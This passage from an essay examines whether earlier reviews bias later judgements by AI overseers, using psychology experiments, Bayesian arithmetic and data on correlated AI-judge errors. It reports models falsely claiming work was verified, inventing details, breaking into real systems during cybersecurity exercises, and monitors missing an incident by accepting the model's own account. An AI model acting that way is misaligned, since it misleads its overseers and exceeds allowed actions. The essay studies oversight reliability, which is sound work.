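# Whether reviewing a model's earlier behaviour biases later judgements of the same behaviour

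## Repeated review and what would count as bias

AI companies assess their models' behaviour repeatedly, during training, before release and afterwards. By the time they assess a new case, the people and programs involved have often seen the model's earlier outputs, given a verdict on them, or learned what someone else concluded. Psychologists have studied for decades how prior knowledge of this kind affects judgement. The question for AI oversight is whether it distorts an assessor's later conclusions about the same behaviour, and if so, in which direction and by how much.

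Suppose a reviewer at one of these companies reads a transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did in one task. It comes from a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in development. The model had rebuilt a reporting tool and told its user that it had verified the work end to end, but it had only run offline checks, and the tool failed as soon as the user started it. A few weeks later the reviewer reads a transcript from the next checkpoint. This time the model ran its code, then made further changes without running it again, and described the result as verified by that night's run. The transcript could show another false report or just loose wording about edits too small to matter, and the reviewer's memory of the earlier checkpoint could affect which reading they choose.

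The reviewer is invented, but both episodes are real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the developer's published account of how it tested the models) describes them, though both come from one near-final version rather than two checkpoints. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of that version, Anthropic counted 16 in which the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and 3 in which it invented details it had never observed. Anthropic treated the episode with the late edits more gently, mentioning it as an inaccuracy in a session that it called largely successful.

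A reviewer who remembers the first episode might see the second as more of the same, or as trivial. The first episode might also deserve some weight, since it is reasonable to suspect a model that has misreported its tests before. Most of the difficulty is in telling these possibilities apart.

### Who reviews models, and how they come to look again

An overseer is a human reviewer or AI judge that assesses a model's behaviour. An AI judge is a language model that scores, approves or classifies a model's output, sometimes its own. AI judges now do nearly all of the reading. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. At OpenAI, the published numbers imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of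 internal coding sessions were escalated for review.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also mentions crowd workers who carry out safety evaluations and outside evaluators who test different iterations of the same model, for example with and without its harmlessness training. Anyone who tests several iterations is almost by definition a repeat reviewer, as is anyone who worked on both system cards, which came out less than three months apart. However, the published counts are of transcripts, so they don't show how often one person reviews the same model more than once.

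A flagged transcript may also be reviewed more than once. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions had wrongly described the exercises as cut off from the internet. Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. Later that year it reviewed the same transcripts with more methods, including rerunning a model from a chosen point after editing the evidence it saw. It then reached a harsher judgement, that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

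Revision loops produce repeated review on a smaller scale. An overseer criticises a draft, the model changes it, and the same overseer reviews the new version. Automated code review could work this way. For example, in the session with the late edits, Claude addressed comments from a review program before finishing.

Repeated review also happens when a reviewer handles many cases in one sitting. When an AI judge scores twenty transcripts in a single conversation, the first nineteen and its scores for them are still in its context when it scores the last. Opening a new conversation clears them, but human reviewers can't clear their memories this way. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, went through about 1,300 transcripts of a single hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the visit grew from two planned days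 to six. By the end, reviewers in that position have read many versions of the same events.

Finally, the result of a first screening may influence later reviewers. The 50 or so transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week reach them after automated filtering and with AI summaries, so reviewers know from the outset that an earlier step found each case suspicious. Reviewers also never see the cases that the screening discards, so they can't dispute those decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators count how many flagged cases the filters discard before a reviewer gets them, which seems sensible. The cases that do get through are a poor sample of the model's ordinary conduct, and a reviewer who judges the model by them will probably think it worse than it is.

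### What the overseer has seen, and what "the same behaviour" means

An exposure is whatever the overseer has seen before judging, such as the model's earlier outputs, the overseer's own earlier verdict, or someone else's verdict. In real work these tend to occur together. The reviewer in the opening example has both read the first transcript and condemned it, and an experiment has to separate the two to find out which one matters. Unlike someone who has only seen the earlier output, a person who wrote "misreported its tests" in a file has an earlier verdict to defend. Someone else's verdict may rest on evidence that the present overseer never saw, in which case ignoring it would discard information, but it may equally be a mistake that the present overseer is about to inherit. An independent judgement, one made without knowledge of other judgements or items, at least avoids inheriting errors.

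A reviewer can also adopt a verdict from the model under review. When Anthropic tested whether a new set of monitors would have caught its incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5. They read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation. The monitors accepted that account, in effect adopting the model's verdict on its own behaviour.

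"The same behaviour" is also ambiguous. In the strictest sense it means the identical item, for example one transcript read twice. The facts have not changed between the readings, so a different verdict needs a reason, such as new evidence or a new standard. The phrase can also mean a revised version, as in a revision loop. In that case the right answer may well have changed, because the fault may be gone, so the overseer has to judge the new draft rather than the old one.

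In the loosest sense, "the same behaviour" means a comparable act by the same model, as in the opening example. Whether the later statement is false depends on what the model did on the later occasion, and the earlier falsehood can only make it more or less likely. Even "the same model" is a loose description when the next checkpoint has had more training, possibly to correct this fault. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, so a reviewer who was as suspicious of it as of Mythos 5 would be somewhat out of date.

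### Ways an earlier review could bend a later one

Carry-over bias is the change in a judgement caused by an exposure that should not have affected it. The change can go in either direction.

Assimilation pulls the later judgement towards the earlier behaviour or verdict. The reviewer who remembers the crashed reporting tool marks the ambiguous sentence as a false report, where a newcomer would have let it pass as sloppy. Assimilation can also favour the model, as when a reviewer who has read thirty honest transcripts gives a real misreport the benefit of the doubt. Contrast pushes the later judgement away from the earlier behaviour, so average work looks good after poor work, and an exaggerated claim about one test run looks harmless after a wholly invented one.

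Assimilation and contrast can cancel out in a team's average score. If half of the team assimilates and the other half contrasts, the average may not change even though nearly every member's scores have shifted.

Anchoring is the shift of a judgement towards a stated value. For example, a reviewer who would have rated a transcript's severity 5 out of 10 rates it 7 after seeing a monitor's score of 8 at the top of the page.

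Confirmation bias affects how people handle evidence before they reach a verdict. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. For example, a reviewer who already suspects dishonesty might confirm that the test run is missing from the log but never check whether the late edits touched anything a test would exercise. Seeking evidence and weighing it are separate habits, and psychologists try to measure them separately. In one task described in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, participants choose interview questions to find out whether a candidate is, say, extroverted, and biased participants favour questions that assume the answer. The same work found no earlier study with a reliable objective measure of confirmation bias, so a company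 could not have used an established test to choose its least biased reviewers.

Repetition alone may also make a fault look milder. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) found in seven experiments with 3,301 participants that people judged a misdeed less severely after reading the same description of it several times. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) found the same effect with news headlines sent to people's phones over about two weeks, and the repeated wrongdoings also seemed more believable. A reviewer reading a model's fortieth false "all tests pass" might be more certain than ever that the model does this, yet mind it less. This is a guess, because both papers studied members of the public reading short descriptions, and direct tests on staff who review models for safety appear to be rare.

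### The same item, with and without the exposure

Asking reviewers whether having seen the behaviour before affected their judgement is not much use, because they can be sincere and wrong. The better method is to compare judgements of the same item made with and without that earlier exposure.

Measuring the effect of earlier exposure in people takes two groups, because nobody can read a transcript for the first time twice. Participants are assigned at random so that the groups don't differ systematically in other ways. One group reads the earlier checkpoint's misreport and then the ambiguous transcript. The other reads only the ambiguous transcript, or reads something unrelated first so that both groups are equally tired. With an AI judge, the experimenter can give the same model the same transcript in two fresh conversations, one with the earlier misreport and one without, and repeat the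 comparison many times if the model's answers vary. This makes experiments on AI judges less expensive and better controlled than is usual in psychology.

According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The same design can test for carry-over bias if the model is told an earlier verdict instead of the author's name.

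A difference between the two conditions shows that the exposure changed the judgement, but not that it made the judgement worse. In the Anthropic incidents, the company read the same transcripts twice and reached a different verdict the second time, based on more evidence. Anthropic itself said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. Refusing to change the verdict would have been a mistake. The harsher second verdict also doesn't prove that the first had no influence on the people who revised it, because showing that would require a team who had never heard of the July verdict. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently of the company, but both of Anthropic's verdicts are public, so METR's staff can read them.

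The experiment therefore needs a standard to score judgements against, preferably a known answer. If the experimenter knows whether the model really ran the test, they can count errors in each condition. The Mythos 5 incident provides a rough example. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the exercise, one at a time and without the preceding context. The fresh copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. The system was real, so the accumulated context had made the model's reading less accurate. This comparison doesn't show whether the error came from the instruction that described a simulation or from the model's own earlier conclusions. The model was also carrying out a task at the time rather than overseeing one.

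Where no correct answer exists, experimenters can assign the earlier score at random. If a coin toss decides whether a reviewer sees "previously rated 8" or "previously rated 3" above the same transcript, the number carries no information about the transcript, and any shift towards it is an error in the resulting judgement. The reviewer's reasoning may still be reasonable, because people are often right to trust a colleague's score and the experiment gave them a fake one. Outside the laboratory, the earlier score usually does carry information, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much weight it deserves.

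### Reading the numbers

Suppose 30 of 100 transcripts contain a false report. Reviewers who haven't seen an earlier misreport flag 21 of those 30 and wrongly flag 7 of the 70 honest transcripts. Reviewers who have seen one flag 27 of the 30 and 21 of the 70. Their catch rate is 90% instead of 70%, and their false-alarm rate is 30% instead of 10%. Both rates are 20 percentage points higher, but the false-alarm rate has tripled. The exposed reviewers are right about 76 transcripts, compared with 84 for the others. Whether that makes them worse reviewers depends on how harmful a missed misreport is compared with a false accusation, which statistics can't settle.

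When overseers give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, studies often report Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely individual scores scatter:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean with exposure} - \text{mean without}}{s}$$

If severity ratings average 6.0 with the exposure and 5.5 without it, and *s* is 2, then d is 0.25. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A d of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen exposed rating is higher than a randomly chosen unexposed one about 57% of the time, against 50% if the exposure had no effect. This difference is nearly negligible for a single transcript, but if the company escalates everything rated 7 or above, and the ratings follow a bell curve, it raises the share of escalated cases from about 23% to 31%. Some studies have the same people judge in both conditions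 and divide the average change by the scatter of the individual changes instead, which can give quite a different d from the same data.

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated a number. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. In the invented example, if a different person made each judgement, the interval around the 20-point rise in false alarms runs from about 7 to 33 points. The interval around the equally large rise in catches is wider, from almost zero to about 40 points, because only 30 transcripts contained anything to catch. If an interval includes zero, researchers can't rule out the possibility that there is no effect, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that there is none.

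Comparing the intervals around two separate scores takes more care. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Mythos 5 scored 161.29 (95% interval 157.32 to 165.39), and the best version of its predecessor scored 158.91 (156.19 to 162.84). The intervals overlap a good deal, so the newer model's lead is less certain than it looks from the scores alone, but the overlap doesn't prove there is no lead. Judging that requires the interval around the difference between the scores. The same applies to any comparison of judgements with and without an exposure.

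## When an earlier review should change a later judgement

A reviewer who remembers that a model misreported its tests last month knows something useful about that model, so it seems odd to call it a bias when that knowledge affects the next verdict. Using it follows the philosophical principle of total evidence, which is that anyone drawing a conclusion should use all the relevant evidence they have. Rudolf Carnap, one of the principle's best-known defenders, imagined a judge who disregards some relevant facts when working out how likely it is that a defendant is guilty. Carnap wrote that everybody would think this wrong, and a reviewer who ignores a model's record seems much like that judge.

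AI companies already use track records as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that its models might sabotage the work they do, lists experience with prior models as one source of prior expectations. Two months later Anthropic listed the same kind of evidence for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier report of this type, the evidence it received included information about the model's similarity to previous generations. This is reasonable, because if several generations of models trained in much the same way have behaved well, the next one probably will too.

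The objection holds when the question is what to believe about a model, but a reviewer's job is often to tell someone else what one transcript shows.

### What the model is like and what the transcript shows

In *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) describe a forensic examiner with a poor-quality fingerprint from a crime scene. The print alone doesn't support an identification, but the examiner learns that a DNA test implicated the suspect, and so reports a match. This probably makes the examiner more accurate, because DNA tests are more reliable than fingerprint comparison. But the court will also hear from the DNA expert, and a judge who treats the two reports as separate evidence will count the DNA result twice. The psychologist Jeff Kukucka, whom they quote, points out that a person with no training could do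 respectably well by repeating the DNA result, but that person's report would give the court no new information.

In the criminalist's paradox, extra information can make a single report more reliable but less useful. Sikorski and Gebharter agree with Carnap that the judge should consider everything, including the DNA result, the alibi and the motive. But the examiner should ignore most of this information so that the judge can count each item only once.

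The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* allows the examiner to use information that helps estimate how probable the physical evidence would be if the suspect had left the print, or how probable it would be if someone else had. The examiner may consider the surface the print came from, because a curved surface distorts prints, but not a confession, a criminal record, or another examiner's finding that the suspect touched a different object at the scene.

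Bayes' rule separates the two jobs in the same way:

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before reading} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the transcript is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the ambiguous transcript from the opening example, the model edited its code after the last test run and still called it verified. Suppose this transcript is twice as probable if the model was misreporting as it is if the model was just wording things loosely. If the model misreports in 10% of such cases, the odds that it was misreporting rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. If it misreports in 40% of them, the odds rise from 2:3 to 4:3, or 57%. Two reviewers could reach these very different probabilities even if they read the transcript in exactly the same way. The likelihood ratio of 2 comes from the transcript, and memories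 of an earlier checkpoint's misconduct shouldn't change it.

A rule to ignore everything seen before would be too strict, even for a reviewer whose only job is to describe the transcript. The reviewer might have learned from earlier transcripts that this model writes "verified" whenever a syntax check passes. Knowing this helps them estimate how probable the wording is under each hypothesis, much as knowing about the curved surface helps the fingerprint examiner.

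Hiding a model's track record from the reviewer also has drawbacks. If a single reviewer's verdict decides whether a case goes any further, nobody will add the track record later, so that information is lost. AI judges that ignore earlier verdicts can also miss the corrections in them. Sikorski and Gebharter limit their argument to well-defined procedures, and they accept that in looser ones, such as interviews and case studies, it may be unclear what counts as relevant. Reading a transcript for signs of dishonesty is probably closer to an interview than to a fingerprint comparison. Sikorski and Gebharter also note that nobody has tested on real verdicts whether contaminated forensic reports do the harm they predict, although a simulation supports their prediction.

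### Counting one transcript twice

Suppose a checkpoint has a 20% chance of being prone to misreporting, and a company has two transcripts from it. Each transcript is three times as probable from a prone checkpoint as from an honest one, and the two are otherwise unrelated. The first reviewer reads the first transcript and reports a likelihood ratio of 3. The second reviewer is supposed to report on the second transcript but has read both, and reports a ratio of 9 without saying that it includes the first. A manager who assumes the reports are independent multiplies 3 by 9, which counts the first transcript twice.

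| Evidence in the calculation | Odds that the checkpoint is prone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:4 | 0.20 |
| First transcript | 3:4 | 0.43 |
| Both transcripts, once each | 9:4 | 0.69 |
| Both transcripts, the first one twice | 27:4 | 0.87 |

Everyone's arithmetic is correct, and the second reviewer's 9 would have been right if the question had been about the checkpoint as a whole. But the manager ends up at 87% instead of 69%, which could easily be the difference between investigating a checkpoint and discarding it. The manager could correct the calculation by dividing by the extra 3, but only if they knew it was there. The second reviewer may not know either, because this sort of influence can be unconscious, as the National Commission on Forensic Science warns.

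People often fail to correct for an overlap even when they know about it. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate a number from four computer-generated signals. In one task, the first group saw the signals 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The second group saw the 12 and then its average with each of the other signals, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. These four messages contain the same information as the original signals, and the participants had passed a quiz on how the computers produced them. The second group's median estimate was still 9.1, compared with 8 in the first group. Averaging the four messages without correcting for the overlap gives 9.88.

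The same thing happened in nine of the ten tasks. Most people corrected for the overlap either almost completely or hardly at all, a split that isn't visible in the group averages. Tripling the payment for accuracy didn't help, but simplifying the problem from four signals to two nearly eliminated the error. The error also shrank a great deal when the same participants worked with both kinds of information, which drew their attention to the overlap.

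This is fairly encouraging for a manager who has to combine two reports. But Enke and Zimmermann told their participants exactly how the signals overlapped, whereas a manager would often have to guess. The experiment also tested how people combine numbers, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer who has read one transcript can keep it from influencing a report on another.

An earlier transcript should count for less when it comes from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose later training had a 50% chance of removing a tendency to misreport and no chance of creating one. After the first transcript, the older checkpoint has a 43% chance of having the tendency, so the newer one has about a 21% chance. A suspicious transcript from the newer checkpoint then raises that to 45%, compared with 69% if both transcripts came from the same checkpoint. A reviewer who gives the earlier transcript full weight will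 therefore overestimate the newer checkpoint's chance of having the tendency, even if their only job is to assess that checkpoint.

Double counting can also make a model look better than the evidence supports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists experience with prior models separately from its alignment findings for the current ones. If the people who produced those findings gave ambiguous transcripts the benefit of the doubt because they were used to well-behaved models, the earlier models' good record would count twice in the conclusion, despite being listed separately.

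### An observer who misreads contrary evidence

In the double-counting example, both reviewers read their transcripts correctly. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents a mathematical model of an observer who misreads evidence.

The observer starts undecided between two hypotheses, for example that a checkpoint is prone to misreporting and that it is honest. Signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the truth with probability *t*, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Once the observer leans towards one hypothesis, they misread each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability *q*. They don't know that they do this, so they apply Bayes' rule correctly to what they think they saw. An observer with *q* = 0 reasons perfectly, while one with *q* = 1 permanently favours whichever hypothesis the first signal supported.

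Now suppose the checkpoint is prone and the observer believes that it is honest. A signal supports the mistaken belief with probability 1 − *t*. It contradicts the belief with probability *t*, but the observer misreads a fraction *q* of the contradictions. The share of signals that seem supportive is therefore (1 − *t*) + *qt*, and a little algebra shows when they are the majority:

$$(1-t) + qt > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad q > 1 - \frac{1}{2t}$$

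For signals that are right 70% of the time, the threshold is a misreading rate of 0.29. An observer who misreads 30% of the contrary signals sees support for the wrong belief in 51% of all signals, even though 70% of them contradict it. Further reading then tends to entrench the mistake, so reviewers may not correct themselves by looking at more transcripts.

Below the threshold, an observer with an unlimited supply of evidence always reaches the truth eventually. Above it, some observers become permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis. This risk grows gradually as *q* rises. With *t* = 0.7, Rabin and Schrag's formula gives a risk of about 2% when *q* is 0.3 and 19% when *q* is 0.5. Less accurate signals increase the risk. With *q* at 0.5, it is 13% when signals are right 75% of the time and 34% when they are right 60% of the time.

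These figures are for an observer who starts undecided. If the signals are weak enough, an observer who starts out leaning towards the wrong hypothesis will almost surely stick with it for any bias *q* above zero, however small. Rabin and Schrag caution against overemphasising this result, because people may not pay attention to such weak evidence. But borderline transcripts are weak evidence almost by definition, so a reviewer who inherits a mistaken verdict and then reads mostly borderline cases has about the worst chance in the model of correcting it.

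The paper's more general result is that someone who knows only how many signals the observer perceived on each side, and not their order, should always have less confidence in the favoured hypothesis than the observer has. In an extreme example, signals are right 75% of the time, the observer misreads 95% of contrary ones, and they have counted four signals for a hypothesis and three against. They think the hypothesis is 75% likely to be true, but the correct figure is about 39%, because the supporting signals are mostly misreadings, while the three contrary ones were noticed despite the bias. With a bias this strong, such a mixed record occurs in only about one case in two hundred. On average, biased observers in the model still favour the correct hypothesis more often than the wrong one.

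The model also suggests how a manager should treat reports from a reviewer who has already made up their mind. Take *t* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, and a reviewer who believes that a checkpoint is prone to misreporting. If it is, the reviewer will read 85% of its transcripts as further evidence of misreporting, but if it is honest, they will still read 65% that way. Another damning report from this reviewer therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, compared with 2.3 from an unbiased one. But a report that clears the checkpoint keeps its full 2.3 in the other direction, since the bias never produces such reports. Rabin and Schrag also point out that people who have only recently changed their minds are likely to be less confident in their new view than they should be, because they probably misread some of the evidence for it while they still held the old one.

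### Two reviewers who make the same mistakes

A company might ask for a second review to catch what the first one missed. How much that helps depends on whether the second reviewer makes different mistakes. If each reviewer misses a fraction *p* of faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

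If each reviewer misses 10% of faults (*p* = 0.1) and their errors are independent, both miss 1% of faults. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second reviewer then misses 55% of the faults that the first missed, rather than 10%.

Engineers who assess the risk of operator error in nuclear plants have used the same arithmetic for more than forty years. Under the "high dependence" setting in their standard handbook, a 10% error rate becomes 55% once the preceding action has failed. Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gives no documented basis for its settings and recommends revising them when data become available. They have started to do so with student operators on a simulator. The high setting assumes 50% dependence, while their estimates for eight pairs of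 actions ranged from 20% to 100%, though each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which both actions failed. The 0.5 in the example above was also chosen for convenience, and nobody has measured the actual value in people who review AI models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using frontier models from different companies didn't help much, because they shared errors about as often as three Gemini models did. On a set of safety comparisons, where the three judges were right only 71% of the time on average, the correlation was 0.60.

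Correlation also limits what a company gains by adding judges. A panel of *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing frontier judges with weaker open-weight ones, whose errors were largely different. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the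 three frontier judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%), so independence isn't worth having at any price.

An AI judge can also make the same errors as the model it assesses. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves, which inflates the scores of models less accurate than the judge.

Carry-over bias didn't cause any of these correlations, since the judges never saw each other's verdicts. Two overseers can make the same mistake because they had similar training or because the case is hard. So agreement between a first and a second reviewer doesn't prove that the first influenced the second, and hiding the first verdict won't make their errors fully independent. Showing the second reviewer the first verdict could well increase the correlation, but the formulas can't be used to calculate by how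 much.

### What theory leaves open

The predictions of Rabin and Schrag's model depend almost entirely on *q*, the size of the bias, which has to be measured in experiments. If signals are right 70% of the time, observers with a *q* of 0.1 become somewhat overconfident but eventually reach the truth, while almost one in five observers with a *q* of 0.5 stay permanently wrong. Either value seems plausible for a person who reads transcripts all day, and *q* could vary considerably between reviewers, as the split among Enke and Zimmermann's participants suggests.

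Theory doesn't settle the direction either. Rabin and Schrag's observer can only assimilate, because their model doesn't include contrast or the softening effect of repetition that Effron found. The model also treats good and bad first impressions alike, though their real effects may differ. *First Impression Bias*, a study of professional equity analysts, found that their forecasts stayed too pessimistic about firms that had done badly just before the analysts began following them, and too optimistic about firms that had done well. The negative impressions had larger and longer-lasting effects. If AI reviewers resemble equity analysts in this respect, a bad first impression of a checkpoint will be harder to correct than a good one.

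The correct amount of carry-over is uncertain in practice because it depends on how likely the latest round of training was to remove the fault. The 50% in the example above was an assumption. A reviewer who stays suspicious of a new checkpoint may be biased, or may have less confidence in the retraining than their colleagues.

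## Experiments on people who judge the same performer or work again

Psychologists have measured carry-over bias in people who assessed the same lecturer, gymnast or scientific paper more than once. None of these people were reviewing AI models, but like a reviewer of successive checkpoints, they were judging something they already knew. Most experiments on the order of judgements change the performer each time, as when a teacher marks one student after another. The few that keep the performer or the work the same are therefore the closest evidence, although their results are mixed.

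### An average lecture after good or poor ones

Murphy and colleagues (1985), in *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance*, showed 82 people three videotaped lectures by the same lecturer. The first two were either both good or both poor, and the third was the same average lecture for everyone. People who had seen the poor lectures rated the average one higher, which is a contrast effect. They also gave more favourable answers about how often the lecturer had done specific things, so the earlier lectures changed what they reported seeing as well as their overall opinion. If the same happens with AI models, reviewers may score a checkpoint more leniently and list fewer faults after reviewing two very dishonest ones.

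In a second experiment, 71 people watched the same tapes but rated the third lecture from memory a day later. The contrast was weak and not statistically significant. Murphy and colleagues concluded that distorted memories couldn't explain their first result, and suggested that the earlier lectures affect what people notice while they watch. The second experiment doesn't prove that waiting a day removes the effect, because an experiment with 71 people could easily fail to detect a moderate effect.

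Memory can also produce the opposite bias. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), 183 people watched an average lecture, then two good or two poor ones. When they rated the average lecture after a delay, those who had seen the good lectures rated it higher than those who had seen the poor ones. The paper's explanation is that people form a general impression of a lecturer and then mostly recall behaviour that fits it. A reviewer who compares a new checkpoint with their memory of an old one could similarly underestimate how much the model has changed.

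Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, criticised the usual design of these experiments, which compares people who saw good performances with people who saw poor ones and has no group that saw neither. Suppose an average lecture would get 5.0 from people who saw no other lecture, but gets 5.9 after poor lectures and 5.3 after good ones. The poor lectures produced contrast, but the good ones raised the rating towards their own level. Without the 5.0 baseline, both groups would seem to show contrast.

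Those numbers are invented, but Kravitz and Balzer found this pattern when they ran the experiment with 123 students. The usual comparison implied contrast, while better comparisons showed contrast after poor lectures and assimilation after good ones. The assimilation is less certain than the contrast because they also found problems with how they had created the good context. Both shifts were upwards, so some of the change could come from having rated other lectures first. Half of the students had also rated the average lecture a week earlier, which affected the results too. Kravitz and Balzer recommended that researchers stop using the standard design.

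The 1985 experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier behaviour by the same person changes later ratings, but weaker evidence that good and poor behaviour both cause contrast. Bravo and Kravitz (1996), in *Context effects in performance appraisals*, included a control group and had 207 students read scripts about three different instructors. The first two scripts had a contrast effect on ratings of the third instructor when that instructor was average or good, but no effect when the instructor was poor. For the average instructor, poor predecessors had a larger effect than good ones. If the same pattern applies to judgements of AI models, a blatant false report will look bad whatever came before it, while a borderline one may look better after something worse.

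### Gymnastics judges who have seen the element before

In the lecture experiments, the same lecturer gave different lectures. Ste-Marie (1989), in *Effects of Prior Processing on Judging Gymnastics*, studied a case closer to reading a transcript and then a revised version of it. For each short element, she filmed the same gymnast performing it once perfectly and once with a single error in form. Certified Canadian judges watched a series of clips and said whether each contained an error. A few minutes later they watched a second series, in which some clips were exact repeats, some showed the other version of an element from the first series, and some were new.

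Across three experiments, 53 judges were right about 76.2% of the repeated clips, 72.2% of the new ones and 68.4% of those that had changed. Ste-Marie rotated the elements between these three conditions, so the difference doesn't come from some elements being harder to judge. Having seen an element before made judges more accurate if it was unchanged and less accurate if it had changed, as assimilation would predict. *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (2017), an article in the Journal of Young Investigators, describes the mistake in one direction, where judges saw errors that weren't there because the element had contained one the first time.

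The comparison with new clips matters most because it shows how accurate the judges were without the earlier exposure. Compared with that baseline, seeing the earlier clip lowered their accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In the first experiment, which had 24 judges, the drop was 3.3 points and not statistically significant. Only the larger difference between repeated and changed clips was significant. The evidence that memory affects judgements is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it reduces accuracy.

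Judges with 10 to 19 years of experience detected more errors than those with one to three years (73.4% against 59.4% in the second series), but the earlier clips influenced both groups to a similar degree. AI companies therefore may not be able to rely on senior reviewers to resist carry-over bias, although an experiment with 12 people in each group could only have detected a large difference.

In the second experiment, Ste-Marie told 15 judges about the effect and asked them not to let their first judgements influence their second. The gap between repeated and changed clips was still about 5 points, compared with nearly 7 in the first experiment. Ste-Marie and Lee (1991), in *Prior Processing Effects on Gymnastic Judging*, concluded that the warning reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The results only weakly support this conclusion, because the gap was not statistically significant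 with so few judges, the reduction was small, and judges now had the added task of saying whether they had seen each clip before.

The judges' answers to that extra question didn't predict their accuracy. Judges were no more accurate on changed clips that they correctly called new than on those they mistook for repeats. Ste-Marie took this as evidence that judges stay biased even when they notice a change. But a judge might also call a clip new because they had forgotten the element, so the experiment can't show how much noticing helps.

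In the third experiment, when judges saw an error twice in a row, their detection rate rose by only 0.5 points the second time. When ten other clips came in between, it rose by 11.7 points. Ste-Marie's explanation is that judges repeated their previous answer when the clip reappeared immediately, but examined it again after a gap. The experiment had only 14 judges, but it suggests that rereading a transcript straight away may not catch much that the first reading missed.

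The bias can last at least a week. Ste-Marie and Valiquette (1996), in *Enduring memory-influenced biases in gymnastic judging*, tested judges immediately, a day later or a week later. After every delay, judges were most accurate on repeated elements and least accurate on changed ones. Ste-Marie (2003), in *Memory biases in gymnastic judging*, found that the bias persisted when the gymnast wore a different bodysuit but was much weaker when a different gymnast performed the element. A reviewer who thinks of two checkpoints of one model as the same performer may therefore carry more bias between them than between models from different companies.

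Gymnastics judges must judge a brief movement that they can't replay, whereas a reviewer can reread a transcript and check its claims against the log. This should make a memory-based mistake easier to correct, if the reviewer does go back. A reviewer who skims hundreds of transcripts a week is in a position more like the judges'.

### Papers labelled as earlier rejections

In the lecture and gymnastics experiments, people had seen the earlier performance themselves. Reviewers of AI models often see only another person's or program's verdict, such as a flag from a monitor. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of seeing only a verdict on 133 novice reviewers, mostly master's and junior PhD students at leading US universities. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished machine-learning papers. Each reviewer had an even chance of being told, in a checklist on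 the first page, that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, had rejected the paper the previous year.

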